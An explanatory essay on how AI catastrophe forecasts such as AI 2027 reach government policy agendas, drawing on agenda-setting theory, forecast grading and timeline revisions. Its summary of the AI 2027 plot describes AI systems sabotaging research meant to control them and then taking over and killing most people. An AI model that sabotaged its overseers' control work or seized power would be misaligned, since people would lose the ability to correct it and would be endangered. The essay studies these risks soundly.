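# How AI Risk Forecasts and Scenarios Reach Government Policy Agendas

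## What a policy agenda is, and what it means for a forecast to reach one

A policy agenda is the set of subjects getting serious attention from people in government at a given time. Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is a fairly recent candidate. Much of the case for including it comes from documents written outside government that describe how AI might develop and what might go wrong. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, with dates, how superhuman AI might arrive, and *AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026. Some people in government read documents like these. Political scientists have spent more than fifty years studying what else has to happen before a government acts.

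### Why most subjects never get attention

Officials face far more problems than they can consider. *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) treats this as a limit on every human organization and notes that decision makers give priority to older items. Some of these are unresolved, as medical care was when it kept returning to the US Congress through the 1950s and early 1960s until a law passed. Others, such as Social Security, have been resolved but need adjusting from time to time. A new subject must compete for the remaining time. It also needs the support of a few key decision makers, who control what gets scheduled, and it has to count as government's business. Many Americans long thought that federal aid to education did not, and for decades that belief kept the merits of such aid from getting a serious hearing.

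A problem's size does not determine whether it reaches the agenda either. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018), a synthesis of research on how advocates get their way, concludes that attention depends more on what policymakers already believe, and on how well others persuade them, than on how large a problem is. For example, the EU took up obesity as a policy issue in 2005, although the health effects of being overweight had been apparent long before, as the textbook chapter *Agenda-Setting* points out. Forecasters who assume that a big enough danger will command attention will often be wrong.

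### From public concern to law

"On the agenda" can mean at least four different things. The broadest sense refers to the public agenda, which Cobb and Elder called the systemic agenda. It consists of the controversies that a community accepts as legitimate matters of common concern. AI risk was clearly on the public agenda in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large AI models.

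The governmental agenda is narrower. John Kingdon defined it as the list of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013; first published in 1984). AI in general had reached this agenda in Washington years before ChatGPT. Schiff (2023) analysed 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had gathered, in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*.

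Within the governmental agenda, Kingdon distinguished a shorter decision agenda, which holds only the subjects close to an authoritative decision. The EU's AI law was on the decision agenda in the months before the European Parliament voted on it in March 2024. Cobb and Elder used a single term, the institutional agenda, for the items on a legislature's calendar or a court's docket. Kingdon's distinction is more useful for AI because officials have often taken an AI issue seriously without being anywhere near a decision on it.

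Adoption is the last stage before a policy is carried out. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes it as selecting one policy idea from among its competitors and formally enacting it as public policy. An example is the Parliament's vote for the AI law, followed by the member states' approval. Carrying out the law is a separate stage that can fail in its own ways.

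The word "agenda" makes these levels easy to confuse, and scholars have added to the confusion. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner observed in *A Failure to Communicate* (2013) that media researchers use "agenda setting" for effects on the public, while policy researchers use it for effects on policymakers. So a claim that a scenario "set the agenda" may mean only that newspapers covered it.

Attention to an issue at one level does not automatically spread to the next. Cobb and Elder argued that institutional agendas always lag behind the public one, and that upheavals such as war, depression and technological change widen the lag. As a small illustration from Sweden, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published between 2000 and October 2023, and found 74 that were actually about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these,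 people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Opinion pieces are weak evidence of what ministers are working on, and Swedish politicians wrote few of them partly because the EU, to which Sweden belongs, was writing the law on AI.

In the United States, the public seems to lead Congress on AI to some extent. Signé summarizes a 2024 study in which Schiff compared attention to AI on social media and in Congress. Public discussion of the economics of AI influenced the congressional agenda, but discussion of its ethics did not. Forecasts of catastrophe don't fit neatly into either category, so the result is only suggestive for them. Still, it shows that when the public talks a lot about AI, legislators can end up attending to the issues they already cared about.

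A government can also take a subject seriously for years without preparing to decide on it. In the 63 federal documents, Schiff found a striking amount of attention to ethical concerns, but often no specific proposals to address them. As a preliminary explanation, he suggests that some concerns had no technically feasible remedy and that remedies for others, such as inequality, fit poorly with prevailing American values.

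### Forecasts, scenarios and what they claim

A forecast gives the probability of an event, or the date its author expects it, in a form that others can later score. One example is "a 30 percent chance that AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030." A scenario is a connected story of one way events could unfold. A prescriptive scenario shows what its authors think governments should do, which may be very different from what they expect governments to do.

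Real documents mix these. Kokotajlo and colleagues called *AI 2027* their best guess, said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and added that the work was "not a recommendation or exhortation". *AI 2040: Plan A* is prescriptive. The distinction matters because a forecast fails if, over enough cases to judge, outcomes don't match the probabilities it gave. A prescriptive scenario can fail completely as a prediction and still be good advice, if the steps in it would have worked.

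Readers also mistake a scenario's dates for a forecast. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true. If someone puts a 20 percent chance on 2027 and smaller chances on each of the many years after it, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80 percent chance that AGI does not arrive until later. An official who took 2027 as a firm prediction would think the forecast had failed if AGI did not arrive that year, even though the forecasters themselves had thought that outcome more likely than not.

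What do these documents assert? Five claims recur, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

- Automated AI research: AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, so that progress speeds up, perhaps sharply.
- Superintelligence: AI will come to exceed the best humans at essentially every mental task.
- Loss of control: people may reach a point where they can no longer correct or stop an AI system.
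- Misuse: a person, group or state may use a capable system to do great harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or designing a pathogen.
- Concentration of power: whoever commands the most capable systems, whether a company or a government, may no longer need the cooperation of anyone else.

Many researchers think this is the wrong list. Bruinsma and colleagues recount that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors answered the 2023 pause letter with a statement asking for attention to concrete, near-term harms. The usual examples are job losses, political disinformation and biased systems. The dispute matters for tracing influence because "AI" on a minister's agenda may mean jobs, chips, deepfakes or competition with China, and only sometimes any of the five claims above. Most of the events and statistics in the federal documents that Schiff read concerned economic benefits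 and geopolitics.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon's multiple streams framework is among the most widely used accounts of how a subject reaches the government's agenda. It describes three kinds of activity that happen at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, a condition that people had put up with comes to be seen as a problem government ought to address, because a statistic changes, an existing programme fails, or a sudden event draws attention to it. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government propose, criticize and rework ideas, and those that survive tend to look workable, affordable and compatible with prevailing values. In the politics stream, elections change who holds office, interest groups press their case and the public mood shifts. In treating the streams as largely independent, Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of Michael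 Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972), in which people already have solutions and look for problems they might solve.

Policy changes when someone joins the three streams, a step that Kingdon called coupling. This can happen during a policy window, a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of a decision. Policy entrepreneurs put time, energy and resources into attaching a proposal they favour to a problem that officials have begun to notice. Attention shifts quickly between issues, but a proposal for major change takes years or decades to mature, so anyone who starts drafting when the window opens is too late. Cairney compares the window to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every relevant condition is right.

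On this account, a pure forecast contributes only to the problem stream. It may help officials see a problem, but someone else must have a proposal ready, because, as Cairney notes, policymakers do not dwell on problems they cannot solve. A prescriptive scenario is meant to supply both a problem and a proposal, though its proposals must still withstand specialists' criticism and win majority support.

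The framework has weaknesses. Kingdon designed it to explain how subjects reach the agenda, and later scholars had to extend it to adoption. Signé describes one extension, by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, that splits coupling into two stages. An entrepreneur first joins a problem to a proposal, and then a second round of work, in which vetoes and party numbers matter much more, carries the proposal to a decision. The framework's vocabulary is also loose. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, of which only 334 were described in their abstracts as applying it. An earlier review of more than 300 articles, by Michael Jones and colleagues, found scholars using the same words without sharing definitions. With hindsight, almost any law can look like the meeting of a problem, a proposal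 and a favourable moment, so the framework is useful only where one can say what would have counted as the absence of each.

### How to tell whether a document had influence

Suppose a newly published scenario recommends that AI companies report every very large training run (the computation that produces a new model) to a national office. A year later, a legislature passes a law requiring such reports. Did the scenario influence the law?

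A legislator's remark that she had read a forecast would be the weakest evidence that it had reached the policy agenda. The remark shows that the document reached her, but she may have disbelieved it or already agreed with it, and politicians sometimes mention a much-discussed text to seem informed.

It would mean somewhat more if officials began to repeat the scenario's terms or dates, but how much more depends on how distinctive those are. The introduction to *AI 2027* cites the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all already predicted AGI within five years, and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman on "superintelligence". It also links to a January 2025 *Wall Street Journal* item in which Anthropic's chief executive said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. An official who later spoke of superintelligence by 2027 might have got the word and the year from *AI 2027*,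 or from a newspaper published three months earlier.

The evidence is stronger still when a document's proposals appear in the text of a bill or an order. If the law in the imaginary case contained the same odd reporting threshold or unusual exemption as the scenario, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. A general duty to report would be much weaker evidence, because proposals circulate. As Cairney describes Kingdon's policy stream, one person proposes an idea and many others then reconsider and modify it. The scenario and the bill may therefore both draw on a third paper that neither mentions. A proposal's presence in a bill also does not show how far the bill will get, since even a bill that copies a scenario word for word can die in committee.

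The strongest evidence of a scenario's influence gives some reason to think that the outcome would have been different without it. For example, drafts of a bill might show that a reporting duty first appeared the week after a committee briefing on the scenario. An official with nothing to gain from crediting the scenario might testify that nobody had thought of the duty before. A similar legislature where no one circulated the scenario might have passed a similar law without the duty.

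Such evidence is rare, partly because drafts and briefings tend to stay private. Another reason is that a law needs several things at once, as Kingdon's framework implies. If a law required a frightening event, a finished proposal and a willing majority, it would have failed if any one had been missing, so three different groups can each truthfully say that it depended on them. A particular document also has substitutes, so if this scenario had never appeared, the committee's staff might have picked up another report with much the same recommendation. Showing influence in the full sense means ruling out that possibility, which is hard because the events happened only once.

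The people best placed to describe a document's influence have reasons to exaggerate it. Authors gain readers, reputation and invitations. Funders want to show that their grants achieved something. Opponents benefit too, because presenting a bill as the work of a small group of well-financed alarmists discredits it and gives their own donors a reason to fund resistance. So when a scenario's authors and its fiercest critics agree that it led to a law, their agreement is weak evidence that it did.

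A forecast could also have influenced policy even if no official ever mentions it, since a staff member may copy a paragraph without credit or a minister may present a borrowed idea as her own. Dated drafts and testimony from people with no stake in the answer are better evidence of influence than accounts from the forecasters or officials involved.

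## Why detailed scenarios hold attention, and what the detail costs

*AI 2027* drew a bigger response than its five authors expected. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought likely. He and his colleagues had bet that people who would not finish an abstract argument would finish a story. But a story needs specific details, and each added detail makes it less likely that all of them will come true.

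### How the authors built AI 2027

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had the overall vision for the project. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The group wrote one period at a time. They decided what would happen up to mid-2025, asked what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

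The team based some of the content on extending trends, such as the growth in computing power used to train AI models. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in which each player takes a role and follows its incentives. More than 100 people commented, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and Lifland thinks the rewrite contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

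In the story, AI systems gradually get better at programming. By early 2027 they can nearly automate it, and China steals the model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) of the leading American company, called OpenBrain. AI systems then improve their successors so quickly that superintelligence arrives within about a year. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks a memo about the sabotage to the *New York Times*. A committee of government and company officials must vote on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

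If the committee votes to race on, AI systems with their own goals spread through the economy and the government, have huge numbers of robots built, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works. The authors wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. They added the other partly to show what success might require and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the problem within a few months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

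Detail also made the story hard to change. Lifland recalls that the team could easily adjust the computing figures, but moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. By publication, Kokotajlo's own median date for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028, but the story and its title kept 2027.

### What a story offers that a probability does not

If an adviser tells a minister that there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI within five years, the minister may believe it and still not know who would lose control, what they would be doing at the time, or whether anyone would consult her first. *AI 2027* answers each of these questions. An official in Washington can find the meeting that someone in his job would attend and consider how he would vote. The scenario's readers there included Vice President JD Vance.

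Writing a story can also expose gaps in a plan. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo leads, gives an example from the drafting of what became *AI 2040: Plan A*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers. When they wrote out the steps, they realized that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. A policy paper could have recommended a "verified pause" without anyone noticing this problem. The team added a crash programme to develop the technology.

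The same exercise works on slogans. Many proposals assume that America should beat China to AGI, but anyone who puts that in a story has to describe what happens next, when America has AGI and China is a year behind and frightened. The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that a policy is good just because it works in a plausible story. Its staff also concede that a busy policymaker can scan a list of principles faster than a story. One reader objected that the method assumes governments will follow their incentives, when leaders driven by pride or whim often don't.

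Military planners were using scenarios this way in the 1950s. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, thought officials were avoiding hard questions by treating nuclear war as the end of everything. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he described possible wars that killed from 2 million to 160 million Americans and estimated how long the economy would take to recover from each. He argued that if the outcomes differed that much, it was worth planning for the less terrible ones. Critics replied that describing such wars so calmly made them easier to accept. Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote in *The Year 2000* (1967) that a scenario helps people see how a situation might come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it or change its course.

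Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, wanted to change what managers took for granted. As he recounted in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), his team's first attempt mostly combined high and low values for things the managers already knew were uncertain, and it gave them little to act on. So he took the managers' expectation that oil would stay cheap and plentiful, and asked what would have to happen for them to be right. It would take three miracles at once: companies would have to find enormous new reserves, the producing countries would have to be happy to pump oil as fast as consumers wanted it, and nothing could interrupt supply while there was no spare capacity. In late 1973 Arab producers cut output, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled.

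Wack believed his scenarios had helped Shell react faster than its competitors, though he was judging his own work. Even if he was wrong, his method is useful for AI. An official who dismisses *AI 2027* as far-fetched presumably expects a different future, which may also depend on several unlikely events.

### Why added detail makes a story less probable and more believable

The main objection to detailed scenarios is that adding detail can make them more convincing while making them less likely. The probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one. A scenario is a long list of events that must all happen, so each added event almost always lowers the probability of the whole. Readers rarely multiply these probabilities and instead judge a story partly by how coherent it is and how easily they can picture it, both of which extra detail often improves.

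The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how people judge such combinations in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 university students, 85 percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

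Professionals made the same kind of mistake about world affairs. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the second group's average was more than three times the first's. The invasion gave analysts a reason for the break in relations, and without it they seem to have had trouble imagining why one would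 happen.

This experiment doesn't show that people will believe any story if it is detailed enough, since the analysts considered both events very unlikely. Each analyst also saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent did. An official reading a scenario might ask in how many of 100 possible futures every event in it would happen.

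Suppose a scenario consists of ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten happening is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If each step has an 80 percent chance instead, the total falls to about 11 percent.

| Steps in the story | Each step 90% likely | Each step 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% |
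| 20 | 12% | 1% |

A scenario can therefore be almost certain not to happen even if a reader finds every step quite likely. However, multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If two events each have a 50 percent chance but always occur together, the chance of both is 50 percent, while multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 25 percent. Critics who multiply a dozen separate guesses can easily make a scenario look less likely than it is.

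*AI 2027* tells a story that its writers knew was improbable as a whole. They had to choose what goals their fictional AI would develop, and Lifland recalls giving their choice perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. By that estimate, the whole story had at most a 20 percent chance of coming true, even if everything else in it were certain. The AI Futures Project also warns that writing a detailed scenario can make the writers overestimate its likelihood, because people rate events they can easily imagine as more likely. Probabilities are also hard to fit into a story, since an author can hardly write that the United States nationalizes AGI "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot.

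### Whether one scenario can stand for many

Defenders of scenarios reply that writers have to choose one path to describe, but that it represents a large family of paths with the same general shape, so nobody should judge the scenario by the chance that every detail comes true. If the described path and 39 others each have a 1 percent chance and lead to the same ending, the probability of that ending is 40 percent.

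The reply is arithmetically correct, but whether it defends a particular scenario depends on which details can change without changing the ending. The biological weapon in *AI 2027* is largely such a detail. Lifland says the authors believed that once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals, humans have already lost, so the choice of weapon is incidental. Human extinction is harder to defend, since he puts the chance that such systems would kill everyone at under 50 percent. They might keep people alive because doing so would require very little of them.

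In the scenario, the committee faces its dilemma because AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year while China is close behind. Lifland's median estimate for roughly that transition is two years, but he gives about a 20 percent chance that it takes ten years or more. Ten years would give governments time for elections, treaties and several rounds of legislation, which would change the story.

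If a scenario stands for a family of similar paths, the family's probability doesn't depend on the incidental details, but it still depends on the essential ones. In *AI 2027* these include rapid automation of AI research, AI systems that acquire the wrong goals, a failure to detect or fix this in time, and a race that discourages anyone from stopping. If each of these four had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, all four together would have a 24 percent chance. That is far higher than the probability of the complete plot, and it would give a government good reason to worry. But a reader gripped by the story may finish the race ending feeling that the outcome is much more likely than that.

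An author who chooses the most likely event at every point will produce a story that is too calm. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A cautious author would leave it out every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland thinks the team may have included too few such surprises, although each one would have given critics something specific to mock.

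Forecasters could avoid relying on one story by writing several. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether countries sign a binding safety agreement. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types. This covers more ground than *AI 2027*, but it isn't neutral either. For instance, the staff left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They considered such futures less relevant to policymakers, but not unlikely.

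Reading ten scenarios also takes more effort than reading one gripping story. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for alternatives to their scenario, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. So most readers still know only one of the similar paths that events could take.

### Checking the scenario against events

Detail makes a scenario easier to prove wrong, an advantage its critics often overlook. A claim that the best AI model will score 85 percent on a named test by mid-2025 can be checked by that July, whereas a claim that AI will "transform society in the coming years" is too vague to check.

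Kokotajlo had already published a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, covering the following five years. He correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on AI chip exports. Alexander praised this record in *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that launched the new scenario, and listed some misses. The chip controls came in late 2022, well before Kokotajlo's date of mid-2024, and a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda had not happened.

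In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the opening chapters of *AI 2027* and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the speed in the scenario (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the 85 percent they had predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion, but the company's value reached $500 billion some months later than in the scenario. The scenario also had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while they estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

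The overall figure depends on how one averages, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives 75 percent, while averaging by category, which the authors preferred, gives about 58 to 66 percent. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

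The August review lists some predictions that were clearly wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government starts to take AI seriously in mid-2026 and brings its companies' projects together, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest error was overestimating how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The survey they had chosen to track this showed no increase, although they suspect it was a poor measure.

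The authors assigned these grades themselves and had an obvious interest in doing well, but they published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet so others can check the scoring. A bigger limitation is that the grades cover the undramatic part of the story. The authors also admit that some of the "predictions" for 2025 were already true at publication. Evidence that revenue and test scores rose roughly on schedule is little help in judging whether AI systems will later deceive the people who built them.

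Opponents can also commit to public predictions. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The sceptic explains that being right wouldn't count without having made the prediction publicly.

### Dates that moved in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland had different median dates for AGI, and both kept revising them, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows. The table gives the date by which each man thought AGI was 50 percent likely to have arrived.

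| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Outside critics caused part of the delay. The forecast relied heavily on a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. This measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In one version of the forecast's model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, all the doublings together take *d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + …, which adds up to 10*d*. If the first doubling took four and a half months, AI could handle tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whether it had started from tasks of one minute or one hour.

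Critics objected that the results depended mostly on this assumption, for which there was little evidence. One of them noticed that a graph the authors had circulated did not match a typical run of their model. The authors conceded this and corrected several other errors, and Lifland pushed his median back two years, partly as a result. He still defends such models but acknowledges that changing this one assumption can shift the results a lot.

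Then, in April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so good that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. On 30 September he told a Senate subcommittee that he would guess a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, according to his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

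Six weeks later he and his colleagues had changed their minds again. METR had looked inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. In August the chance of this had been less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They all now thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

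The November forecast could easily be wrong. The authors published it quickly and warned of possible errors, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and shares many of the authors' fears, agreed with the direction of the change. But he put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting.

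Ramez Naam offers a more basic challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used internal data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes the actual tasks staff give it. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. He also estimates that the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high. Some gap was predictable, because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same job up to ten times faster. Naam's figures are strong evidence against reading the time-horizon curve as a description of real work, but weaker evidence against the November forecast, which rests mainly on how fast Anthropic's models have been improving. Naam points out that rising spending may explain part of that improvement, and that Anthropic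 made METR redact the strongest evidence.

Other forecasters have also had a mixed record. Participants in a survey about AI in 2025 expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, found a larger error in the opposite direction. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent test results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An official who discounts *AI 2027* because of its misses and relies on the typical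 expert instead may therefore underestimate progress.

### What a missed date does to a warning

When the AI Futures Project published later dates around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that it had backed down. *The Guardian* reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The project complained that some of these reports exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one. The complaint is correct, but the title *AI 2027* made it predictable that readers would remember that year.

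In *The Good News*, the blogger W. F. Twyman writes that *AI 2027* filled him with dread, which eased when he noticed that the forecast had moved past 2030. He then misread the title of *AI 2040: Plan A* as another delay, this time of thirteen years. *AI 2040* recommends a course of action, and the year in its title was never a forecast for AGI.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew a similar conclusion much earlier. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that they had predicted one AI model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were bunched together and kept overtaking each other. He had a point about the bunching, as Lifland and Kokotajlo later conceded in their grading. But *AI 2027* was then four months old, and the rapid self-improvement in it doesn't begin until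 2027, so it was too early to call that prediction a failure.

A missed date should only slightly reduce trust in a forecaster who gave that date a low probability. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a sceptic gives it 2 percent, and an official trusts them equally. If AGI doesn't arrive, the official should lean towards the sceptic, but only by about 55 to 45, because the forecaster had given that outcome 80 percent and the sceptic 98. If AGI does arrive, she should favour the forecaster by ten to one. An official who heard "2027" as a promise will lose far more trust in the forecaster when the date passes, and may stop listening altogether.

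A forecast can also turn out wrong because governments acted on it. If they slowed AI development in response, AGI would arrive later than predicted and the forecaster would look foolish. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has therefore made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. That is reasonable, but it also gives forecasters an excuse for a missed date whenever a government has taken any action, however small.

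Politicians may discount a warning long before its date has passed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which alarmed many in Congress. A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Axios that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Yet the same lawmaker said that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported creating a special committee on it.

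Others suspect the speaker's motives. According to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Republicans on Capitol Hill dismissed apocalyptic warnings from people at the top of the industry as a money grab. Accurate dates would not remove that suspicion. Officials may be less suspicious of a non-profit forecaster than of an AI company's chief executive, if they notice the difference.

Research on other kinds of warning gives mixed evidence on how much harm false alarms do. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one standard deviation increase in that share went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. *Crying Wolf* (1998), by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, reported a survey of Carolina residents who had faced two hurricanes in one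 summer. Few said that an earlier false alarm had affected their decision to leave. People on that coast know that hurricanes are real and that their paths are hard to predict. The public has no such shared experience with the risks AI forecasters describe, so the effect of false alarms about AI is probably closer to what the tornado study found, or worse.

Officials also have reason to fear ignoring a warning that proves right. In September 2026 the House Intelligence Committee warned that a failure of imagination about AI could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). However, Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), a study of surprise attacks, that analysts who warn more readily will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, until leaders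 stop reacting.

In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme that December after some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized officials for committing to more than they had to at the start, when they could have made the vaccine and waited to see whether the disease spread. They also criticized them for never settling what evidence would make them reconsider, but did not blame them for taking an uncertain danger seriously.

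## How forecasts come before officials

Officials can come across an AI forecast in a podcast, an email, a briefing, a hearing or a role-playing exercise, or their own government may write one. The route affects who hears the forecast and how much of it they hear.

### Press and podcasts

Vice President JD Vance, who said on a podcast that he had read *AI 2027*, is its best-known reader in government. On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat released an interview with Kokotajlo, whom he introduced as "herald of the apocalypse". A few days later he interviewed Vance in Rome. In that interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), Douthat mentioned that his last guest had prophesied AI-driven doom and asked how much Vance worried about the downsides of AI.

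Vance was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He argued that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and he expected AI to give truck drivers safer work and better pay. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots that try to hook them, and about AI making bank accounts and communications networks insecure. "I'm worried about this stuff," he said, adding that he had read the paper by the previous guest, Kokotajlo, but had not listened to the podcast. He did not name the paper.

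Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and the People's Republic of China (PRC) did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He hoped the Pope would offer moral leadership on AI, because he thought the American government was not equipped to do so.

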